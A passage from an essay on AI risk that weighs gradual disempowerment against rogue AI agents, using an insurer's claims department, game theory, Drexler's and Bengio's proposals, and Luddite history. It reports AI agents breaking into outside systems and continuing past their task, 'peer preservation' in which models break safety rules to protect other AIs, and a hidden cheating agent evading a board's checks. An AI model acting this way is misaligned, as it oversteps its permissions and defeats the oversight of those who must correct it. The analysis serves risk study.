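The insurer could do this by sending a random tenth of its claims to human assessors without showing them the system's decisions. This would take 20 people working at the old speed. With 15 per cent turnover, the insurer would train about three newcomers a year, so the skill would be passed on. A random sample would include plenty of ordinary dented cars, and comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal mistakes by both the system and the staff. If the system stopped, the 20 assessors could deal with the most urgent claims and teach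 others, but they could not take over the whole department's work.

People may need a different kind of practice to keep their judgement in everyday life. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, suggests letting students experience AI's mistakes in low-stakes exercises, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. The students decide whether to accept an answer, check it or take it to an expert. In informal classroom observations, Komissarov has seen students become more discerning during such courses, but the method still needs a proper trial.

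Keeping skills in reserve costs money even in years when nobody needs them. By keeping 20 assessors, the insurer saves 90 per cent of its old wage bill for assessors instead of all of it, so a competitor that keeps none can charge slightly less. Airlines are less tempted to skimp on simulator training because regulators require all of them to provide it.

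## Whether obedient AI would be enough

An insurer that wants to keep its human assessors may still feel forced to replace them because its competitors have replaced theirs, even if its AI system never disobeys anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think pressures like this could make people lose control of their societies even if developers learn to make AI obedient. Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, disagrees. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of their scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He takes both dangers seriously but doesn't count gradual disempowerment as a separate one.

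### Davidson's case

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems can't own property, people will own the machines and receive all the income they produce, and can have very capable AI systems invest it for them. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, competition from easily made copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they did become rich, governments could tax more than half of their income and give the revenue to people.

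People with money would also still decide which books, films and AI companions succeed. Some would let AI exploit their weaknesses, but others would see them doing badly and copy the people who were flourishing. Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power, and a group that small could probably agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

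He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their aims and pursued them better could give them more control over what happens. Similarly, a patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the scalpel but is more likely to get well. The comparison is fair as long as the patient can tell good surgeons from bad ones and switch surgeons, but a society that has handed its decisions to AI may not be able to judge or replace its AI systems in this way.

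### Aligned to whom

In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit asked for a clearer account of what "aligned" means. People in this debate use the word in at least four senses:

| What an aligned system does | Example | How people could still lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intentions of its developer or user | A claims system that carries out the board's orders | Every board may order it to replace the staff |
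| Serves the interests of an institution | A ministry's system that protects the ministry, even from the minister | Officials may only approve what it proposes |
| Represents one person | An AI adviser and negotiator for each citizen | The negotiators may fail to reach a deal |
| Pursues what humanity would want after careful thought | None exists | It could be wrong about what people want |

Kulveit mostly uses "aligned" in the first sense, and adds that the system should handle conflicts between its developer's wishes tolerably well. He agrees with Davidson that gradual disempowerment would require misaligned AI if "aligned" were used in the last and most demanding sense. Their dispute is therefore partly about what the word means, but they also disagree about what would happen. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in Kulveit's sense, he would worry much less about gradual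 disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. If the American government's systems served the state, elected politicians might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens would fight this.

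Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. He also asks why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The first objection is strongest where one person can change the system. Constitutions divide authority so that no president or minister alone can redirect the tax office or the courts. This protects citizens from a dictator, but it also prevents any single leader from correcting a system that had begun to serve the institution in ways that harmed the public.

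Ordinary people might not even get obedient AI. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed this in an August 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Nearly everyone wants AI to refuse to help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted version.

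Davidson himself describes how a market could have a similar effect. Even if developers knew how to build truthful AI, customers might prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Companies might then stop selling truthful AI, especially if it said embarrassing things about them, and their own executives might eventually lose access to honest advice. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he expected. He still doubts that the risk is large, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

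### Whether owning capital would protect people

Davidson's case relies heavily on people continuing to own the machines. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against relying on this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which Kulveit cites in his reply. Millidge starts from the landed aristocracy's loss of power during the industrial revolution and gives five reasons why human owners could go the same way:

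- New kinds of capital appear. Factories earned far more than farmland, and computing power or AI systems may earn far more than today's assets.
- Nobody can easily invest in everything. An index fund buys shares in established companies, while much of the growth may come from new ones.
- Owners can't capture all the value. A landlord who knows farming but not manufacturing can't tell how much rent a factory could afford to pay.
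- Small losses accumulate. If 1 per cent of the owners' share goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners have only half of the economy after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, they have less than 1 per cent after seven.
- Managers know more than shareholders about what a company is doing, and shareholders would find a company run by fast and capable AI even harder to follow.

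These are good reasons to expect that today's rich won't remain the richest. But wealth would pass to machines, and not just to other people, only if AI systems could keep what they gained. Millidge assumes independent AI agents that trade and build up their own capital. The remedy in the post is not to build such agents, and Millidge thinks companies have little direct economic reason to build them anyway. Davidson similarly says that competition gives owners no reason to let AI own property. An owner can tell a system to work unsupervised to make as much money as possible, and still keep the money.

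Duvenaud doubts that this arrangement would last. He thinks a society in which the most productive and persuasive beings own nothing is unstable, because they would eventually get power one way or another. AI systems that won property rights by campaigning against their owners' wishes would no longer be obedient, but people might also grant those rights out of sympathy, which obedience wouldn't prevent. One reply to Davidson's post also challenged the idea that competition would keep AI systems poor. The same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, but some companies earn more than they spend and invest the difference.

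Kulveit also worries that property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson replied that this is already true, so he didn't see why people would depend on the state more than they do now. Duvenaud answered that someone who can still earn a wage can recover from a theft. If the government confiscates the savings of an assessor who has a £30,000 salary and £50,000 saved, she can still pay her rent and start saving again. But if nobody will employ her and she lives on £30,000 a year from £750,000 of shares, losing the shares to the government would leave her with nothing to live on and no way to rebuild her wealth. She is richer in the second case but much more exposed to confiscation, so Duvenaud's answer seems right.

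Many people would have no shares to lose. Duvenaud pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, mainly because of rules meant to protect consumers. Another participant objected that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would concentrate wealth among well-connected investors rather than move it to machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, similarly predict that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people who had saved little by the time AI took their jobs could be unable to support themselves afterwards.

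Owning capital could therefore protect people who have a lot of it, provided the state continues to respect their property. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income from the machine economy. He expects the greatest danger after a long period of comfort, when the economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again. A family with an acre of land might then look wasteful to a government that could use the same acre to run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud compares such people to monkeys living in a forest next to a growing city. A single government for the whole city could promise to protect the forest, but without one, somebody will eventually want the last piece of it.

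### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit doubts that formal power would continue to bring real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide the rates or how the money is spent. Future citizens might likewise officially own an economy but have no influence over it.

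One reader of the exchange objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II lost his throne after defying it. James's successor accepted much narrower powers. The American colonies won their independence in a war, and revolutionaries in France executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power when Parliament asked for it, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. The reader concluded that a similar history with AI would begin with machines violently taking over some countries, which is much closer to what Carlsmith fears.

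Another reader offered a less violent explanation. Medieval kings had always depended on powerful landowners, who put up with a royal court because it settled their disputes. As kings gained real power over the landowners, the old reason for having a king disappeared. Both accounts are consistent with Kulveit's main point, that a title can outlast the power it once carried. But the history is poor evidence that a ruler would lose power without noticing, or that anyone could take it without a threat of force. The power went to other people, as it did with the aristocrats.

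Some kings and aristocrats may have given up power because they came to believe they should. They read the best writers of their time, most of whom were commoners and some of whom argued for giving the people more power. Kulveit expects AI to influence people in a similar way. Culture shapes what consumers want, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture has a lot of influence over the demand that Davidson relies on. Kulveit's example is anonymous social media accounts that influence right-wing politics in the United States and are run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money.

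Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud replied that people also own today's clickbait businesses. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait videos, and the producers know the videos are bad, but a producer who makes something better loses viewers. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change this.

The same exchange includes a more hopeful argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked it, partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want to keep human control could make equally engaging material with perhaps 1 per cent of the world's resources for making content. This is a good answer to the fear that people would hear only one side, but it doesn't help much with clickbait, because people already have better things to watch and often don't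 choose them.

### Two firms with obedient AI

A simple game shows how owners can fail to get what they want even when their AI is obedient. Two insurers each have an AI system that always follows orders. Each must decide whether to keep its staff or replace them, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their profits in millions of pounds, with the first firm's profit first.

| | Second firm keeps its staff | Second firm replaces them |
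|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps its staff** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First firm replaces them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second firm keeps its staff, the first earns 4 by replacing its own and 3 by keeping them. If the second replaces its staff, the first earns 2 by replacing and 1 by keeping. Either way, the first firm earns 1 more by replacing, and the same is true for the second. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms therefore replace their staff and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by keeping them.

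*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how such profits could arise. Workers are also customers, so a firm that dismisses its staff reduces sales for every firm in its market. Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 3. Replacing its staff saves a firm 3 but costs the two firms 4 in lost sales, which they share equally. If only one firm replaces its staff, it saves 3 and loses 2, so its profit rises to 4, while the other firm's profit falls to 1. If both replace their staff, each saves 3 and loses 4, so each firm's profit falls to 2.

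More competition makes the problem worse. With ten firms, each would bear only a tenth of the sales it destroyed, so a firm would gain 3 by replacing its staff and lose 0.4. A single firm that owned the whole market would bear the entire loss of 4, so it would keep its staff.

However, the dilemma arises only if the lost sales exceed the savings, and the lost custom of 400 assessors would barely affect two insurers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, replacing a worker saves 70 per cent of a wage and costs all the firms together only 35 per cent of a wage in sales. The firms would then gain from replacing some workers, though in a highly competitive market they would replace twice as many as would maximise their joint profits. If dismissed workers quickly found equally good jobs, the problem would disappear. So the game shows what could happen under certain conditions, and is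 not a forecast for insurance.

A binding agreement between the two firms would help, but a promise alone would not, because each firm would still earn more by breaking it. If a firm had to pay a fine of more than 1 for replacing its staff, it would do better to keep them whatever the other firm did. A tax on replacement could have the same effect. But the firms would need someone to enforce the agreement and perhaps an exemption from competition law, which often forbids such deals between rivals.

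Repetition can also help, as Davidson says in arguing that leaders could cooperate. Suppose the firms play once a year, with an 80 per cent chance each year that the game continues, so they can expect to play for five years. Each threatens to replace its staff permanently if the other does. A firm that keeps its staff can expect to earn 15, while one that replaces them at once can expect 12, from 4 in the first year and 2 in each later year. Keeping staff earns more if the chance of another year is above one half. But a firm that replaces its assessors can't quickly get them back, so one misunderstanding could end the cooperation permanently.

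### Owners who lose control

In this game the owners earn less than they could, but they remain owners. Davidson can therefore say that the game leads to power concentration and not to everyone losing power. The owners would lose control too only if keeping people in charge were a serious handicap in competition.

In another discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its defenders imagined two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expected that to be the first team. A critic answered that the second team's AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gained, so the disadvantage would be tiny. The critic seems right if people only have to set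 the final aims, but not if they have to understand and approve each important decision, because that takes time.

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects a large handicap because he thinks making AI safe will greatly reduce its performance. Even if developers know how to align AI, competition might stop them from doing it. He also thinks some leaders would knowingly give up control. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for giving an AI system unrestricted control afterwards, and rivals would have to make similar deals to keep up. Davidson asks why such a leader wouldn't choose a successor that represents human interests, which would require little sacrifice if AI were well aligned. Krueger answers that people already sacrifice the long term for selfish reasons, and that more powerful tools would make the results worse.

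### Whether cleverer negotiators would help

Duvenaud thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether collective-action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he says he isn't certain which. In a collective-action problem, such as the insurers' game, people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty no human had thought of, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back.

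The insurers could have the same trouble. Together they earn 6 if both keep their staff and 4 if both replace them, so any split of the 6 that gives each firm more than 2 is better for both than no deal. But if each firm's negotiator publicly commits, before talks begin, to accept no less than 3.5, their demands add up to 7 and there is no deal. Krueger likewise notes that cooperation usually leaves people arguing over how to divide the gains, with no clearly correct answer.

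Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public goods games, where everyone gains if all pay into a common fund, but each player gains more by letting the others pay. Models that reason before they answer often failed to sustain cooperation, while traditional language models did better. In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently failed to cooperate in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

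In a one-off game like the insurers', refusing to cooperate earns more whatever the other player does, so we should expect an obedient system to refuse if its owner wants the highest profit. Whether the models can change the game matters more. *CoopEval* compared four ways of encouraging cooperation: repeated play, reputations, contracts that make payments depend on what the players do, and mediators to whom the players can delegate their decisions. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play collapsed when the models kept meeting different partners. All four became more effective under pressure to maximise individual payoffs, which suggests that selfish negotiators can cooperate if they have a way to bind themselves.

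However, the researchers supplied the contracts and mediators, whereas rival states would first have to agree on them. Davidson says one country's AI might have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it would keep a promise. The other country might refuse because it feared that the inspector would pass on its secrets. Duvenaud's interviewer suggested that countries could instead jointly build an AI system to enforce their agreements and let everyone examine it. Duvenaud agrees that coordination will probably become easier in the long run, but he worries that people will lose their influence before then and have no say in the agreements.

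### What they still disagree about

Nobody in this exchange thinks obedient AI would be enough to protect most people. Davidson agrees that states could lose their reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need, and that wealth and power could end up with a small group. Under both his account and Kulveit's, a former assessor with no shares would lose her influence. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether the small group would lose control too.

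Whether obedient AI would be enough depends partly on how many people would have to cooperate. Davidson's optimism is reasonable if only two governments and a few companies matter, because their leaders could meet in one room. But in trying to make the best case against his own view, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of officials and executives with conflicting beliefs. A deal would then be much harder to reach. Those involved might also feel little urgency, since they would expect to stay rich and alive.

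Some of the disagreement is about values. Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he sees a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100. His figure would be only 5 to 10 per cent if he thought that whatever won an unrestrained competition was valuable in itself. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* is closer to that view, arguing that a peaceful transfer of power to AI agents is much less troubling if they deserve control of the future as much as human children do.

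Davidson and Duvenaud disagree less than they seem to about handing decisions to AI. Duvenaud also expects a good future to leave most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of the results if they thought about them carefully. Davidson would want strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned before handing over control. Duvenaud doubts that people facing competition would have time to wait for such evidence, but Davidson expects aligned AI to help them get that time.

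## Whether the function can be had without the agent

Developers could try to build AI systems that do useful work and have no goals of their own, instead of trying to make AI agents obedient. Two well-developed proposals take this approach. The engineer Eric Drexler would divide the work among many limited systems, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build a system that only estimates what is true.

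### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what people want AI to produce, such as a translation, a proof or a spacecraft design. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task, with limited scope, time and resources, and some of them develop new services. Together they could do everything people might want from a general agent, including improving AI itself.

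Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A system may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it takes in a text, returns a text and stops. If developers train it for quality and low cost, they also train away any activity that doesn't help with translation. He expects the well-optimised parts of an AI development system to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A system whose task ends soon also has little reason to gather power for later.

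In the claims office, one service might read the policy, another estimate the repair and another look for fraud. A service from a different supplier would check their conclusions for mistakes. Developers could test each service on its own. They would also improve the services in a separate process, so that no service rewrites itself while in use.

Drexler doesn't think competition would force senior decision-makers to give up authority over their most important decisions, and he expects them to keep it. Machines have to act alone when fractions of a second count, as in missile defence or high-speed trading. But a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a board can pick one quickly if it has to.

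He acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that several linked services might start to behave like an agent. He also thinks people will probably use the services to build a general agent unless somebody prevents it.

Language models have since weakened one of his arguments. He thought that building general ability into a single system would add needless complexity, but one model can now translate, write programs and draft letters. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious problem for him. OpenAI's agents had a bounded task, to find a hidden answer, but this did not limit the means they used. Most of them also carried on after they had the answer, so training had not removed wasted effort either.

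Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people give to a system in a particular social or legal setting, not a property inside it. They warn that calling a model an agent can shift blame away from its developers. An insurer, for example, might well tell an underpaid customer that "the agent" made the decision. Their warning helps decide who should pay compensation, but calling software an agent doesn't change what it can break into.

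### A predictor that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. The paper proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and could act only by reporting probabilities.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging what the theories predict. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short:

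weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × 2^(−length in bits)

Bengio and his co-authors argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would start at a large disadvantage because it would need many extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024.

Averaging protects against overconfidence. Suppose an AI agent at the insurer proposes a change to the payment software. One theory, with a weight of 70 per cent, gives a 1 per cent chance of serious damage. Another, with a weight of 30 per cent, gives a 40 per cent chance. The predictor reports:

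0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%

A system that trusted only the more likely theory would report a 1 per cent chance of serious damage. If the insurer blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance, it would block the change based on the averaged estimate. Bengio's team calls this use of the predictor a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026), which has a similar example about a software patch, recommends combining the predictor with independent checks and operational controls.

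Bengio's team suspects that language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation when they learn to continue human texts. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record who claimed what. If a customer writes that a pipe burst on Tuesday, the data would record that the customer wrote this, and the system would separately estimate whether the pipe did burst.

Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy over many years could gain by making the world more predictable. Some forecasts also make themselves true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and it does. Either forecast would be correct, so a system that preferred one outcome could choose the forecast that produces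 it. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by their distance from the honest answer. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, all of which underestimate harm. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward causing such harm.

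The theorem holds under its assumptions, but nobody has measured R or C for a working system. If C were a billion in this example, the theorem would guarantee nothing. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. The paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished method. LawZero, the non-profit behind the design, calls the work a "fundamental shift" in the development of safe AI in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which goes somewhat beyond what has been shown so far.

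Turning the predictor into an agent would take little effort. Bengio's team pointed out in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal and have a simple program carry out each answer. The team proposes using a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but says technical measures must be backed by laws and treaties.

### Why people turn tools into agents

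Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of AI as a tool, used Google Maps as his example. It calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also do the driving. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect that systems that act will displace systems that only advise.

One is speed. Suppose software needs one minute to assess a claim and a person needs nine to approve the result. Making the software instant would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while removing the person would cut it to one. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult programs, strong players at first chose the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes,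 sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that checks results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Chai and Railton describe inquiry as a form of agency. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

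That last argument is only about ability, and a buyer may give up some ability for safety. Bengio's team also partly answers the point about learning. Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would most reduce its uncertainty, and people could then decide whether to run it. This keeps much of the benefit of choosing experiments, but it doesn't solve the problem of speed, because each experiment still has to wait for a human decision.

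Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change but expects the commercial pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if nobody set out to build one.

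### Long jobs in 2026

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well, since the leading AI companies now build agents that can work alone for many hours. The Anthropic models that got into outside systems, for example, were active for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each test run. People still have some control over these agents, but they don't always use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents before the July break-in, but they let the test continue after the first warning.

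On a large job, supervision may not involve much checking. Suppose an agent takes ten days to rewrite a program of 480,000 lines in another programming language, with one engineer supervising it. Working eight hours a day, the engineer would have to get through 100 lines a minute to read the whole result. The engineer would still be supervising, but would have to rely mostly on automatic tests.

Such tests work unusually well for rewriting a program, because the old program shows what the new one should do and a computer can compare the two automatically. An insurer has no correct answer to compare against when it handles a burst-pipe claim, so it would need people for longer to check the results properly.

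A job like this rewrite would fit Drexler's model, since somebody chose it and it ends when the new program works. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, and the agents only plan how to reach them.

### What a goalless substitute leaves in place

Suppose Bengio's design works perfectly and the insurer buys it. The predictor estimates how likely each claim is to be valid and what the repair should cost. A short program then pays every claim that is at least 95 per cent likely to be valid and requests more evidence for the others. Neither the predictor nor the program has goals, so no hidden goal can lead them to underpay customers or mislead auditors.

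The 200 assessors lose their jobs anyway, and after some years the firm can't settle claims without the system. A machine can cause displacement and dependence just by doing the work well enough, but it needs a goal to become a rogue agent. Removing the goal therefore removes the danger that Carlsmith describes but barely reduces the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Neither Drexler nor Bengio claims otherwise. Drexler lists employment among the things AI services could disrupt. His argument that senior people will keep their authority reassures the insurer's board but not its assessors. He notes that law and ethics require human oversight in fields such as medical research, which would preserve some jobs there. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible", and that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

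A safe substitute could speed up replacement. Suppose the assessors cost £10 million a year and an AI agent would cost £2 million, a saving of £8 million. If the board sees a 2 per cent chance each year that the agent will cause a £500 million disaster, the expected loss of £10 million exceeds the saving, so the board keeps its staff. A goalless predictor at the same price might reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent. The expected loss would then be £0.5 million, and the board would replace the staff.

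This is a reasonable inference, since organisations adopt AI more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The effect would be small if most boards ignored the risk of a rogue agent, because they would buy the agent anyway. A predictor that was slower or less capable than an agent might delay replacement. None of this is a reason to protect jobs by preferring dangerous AI, but a country adopting safer systems would need its plans for displaced workers and lost skills sooner.

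### How the two risks feed each other

The two dangers can also make each other worse in at least three ways. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe doesn't establish the whole path, and in each of these cases the early steps have better support than the later ones.

Lost expertise makes an agent harder to check. The experiment with junior programmers gives some direct evidence that relying on AI can weaken the skills needed for checking, though the evidence from experienced doctors is mixed. None of those studies tested whether people with weaker skills would miss a system that was deliberately hiding something, so this is an inference, though it would be surprising if they were better at catching it.

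An insurer without experts would probably use one AI system to check another. That may not be safe if the checker is also an agent. *AI Safety* describes "peer preservation", an observed behaviour in which an AI model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. This is a good reason to use a checker without goals, and checking is perhaps the most valuable use of Bengio's predictor. But the insurer would then depend on the predictor too, which could still make mistakes, and might have nobody left who could spot them.

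Reliance also makes a suspect system more expensive to switch off. The cost itself is well documented, for example in the attack on Change Healthcare. The inference is that such costs would persuade people to leave a dangerous system running. A simple calculation shows why they might. If the board only wants to minimise its expected loss, it should stop the system when:

chance that the system is cheating > cost of stopping it ÷ damage if it is cheating and stays on

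Suppose the damage would be £50 million. With 200 assessors ready to take over, stopping the system for an investigation might cost £1 million, so a 2 per cent suspicion is enough to justify it. With no assessors, stopping might cost £20 million, and the board should wait until it is 40 per cent sure. By then a capable agent would have had much longer to hide what it was doing. Cutting off Fable 5 was relatively easy in this respect because hardly anyone relied on it yet.

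Finally, officials who have been replaced can't refuse an order, and there is good historical evidence that refusals matter. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusals might also protect against a rogue agent. If one forged a minister's order to cut off a city's electricity, a human engineer might call the ministry to check, while an automated control room might carry it out. No government has yet replaced enough of its staff to test this.

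AI systems that replace people can still refuse some orders if developers train them to, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the July attack. But a predictor without goals has no objections of its own. Its guardrail blocks whatever exceeds the permitted level of risk, and somebody has to set that level and decide what counts as harm. The insurer's board could raise the limit from 5 to 50 per cent in an afternoon. It would have to persuade or replace 200 assessors to get the same result from them, and any of them could call the regulator.

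## Whether societies would notice and push back

The 200 assessors would probably object long before the insurer dismissed the last of them. They might go on strike, campaign for a law against automated claims or smash the computers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that accounts of gradual harm from AI leave out reactions like these. He concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions. In his view, both include only feedback that makes a bad situation worse, portray people as onlookers and have every country follow the same path.

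Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene and suggest ways to do it. They also consider revolt, but expect surveillance and automated security forces to defeat it. But they explain in much more detail how people would lose influence than how people would try to keep it.

### How people could change the course

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process. One is that people act on their interpretation of events. If a firm dismisses 500 people because of a bad investment but blames AI, voters may turn against AI. Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced the hiring of young workers, but the political reaction will depend more on whom the public blames than on the actual effect. Jedlička thinks that expecting superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from a technological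 singularity, in which the AI itself causes a sudden break.

Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. Jedlička expects people who have lost work or independence to form movements against AI, and he thinks today's skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. But AI companies, their employees and their suppliers would have more money and good reasons to organise on the other side.

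Early choices can also be hard to undo, which Jedlička calls lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between the rails, and later railways had to fit the existing network. Early decisions about who may copy and run AI models could have similarly lasting effects. However, lock-in supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument at least as much as Jedlička's, because an insurer with no assessors left is also locked in.

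Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does and may cope better with job losses. China's Communist Party can control how firms use AI. People in one country could therefore learn from another's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that held back on AI might become poorer and weaker than the rest.

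The last mechanism is psychological. According to reactance theory, people try to restore their freedom when they feel that something threatens it, so an overbearing AI system might provoke resistance. But people also grow fond of machines. Jedlička cites a study in which, within days, children formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak. Someone who loves an AI companion may well vote against restricting it.

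These mechanisms make a smooth, uniform decline less likely, but they don't show that people would stop it. Jedlička acknowledges that he has no systematic way to tell when each mechanism would be decisive. He also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

### What the Luddites wanted

Machine-breaking is a good test of Jedlička's argument because workers did fight back. He describes the Luddites as textile workers who protested against power looms in 1811 and 1812, but Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, writes that power looms were the main target only in Lancashire and Cheshire. The movement began among Nottinghamshire stocking-makers, whose trade had used knitting frames for about two centuries. They objected to low pay, untrained workers and wide frames that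 employers used to make cheap, inferior stockings.

In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed small parts from their knitting frames and left them in churches, to be held until employers agreed to fair terms. When the employers refused, a crowd broke about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers destroyed all the wide frames in one hosier's house and left the ordinary ones alone. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, objected more directly to technology and attacked the shearing frames that did their job.

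Many textile workers had already tried peaceful methods. The National Archives mentions formal petitions, public protests and letters to officials. In 1809, Parliament had nevertheless repealed an old law against hiring untrained workers in the woollen trades. A later petition with a reported 130,000 signatures achieved nothing.

The government responded with about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO. In 1812 Parliament made breaking frames punishable by death. The maximum penalty had previously been fourteen years' transportation. The main wave of attacks had ended by that December, partly because of this repression and partly because trade improved.

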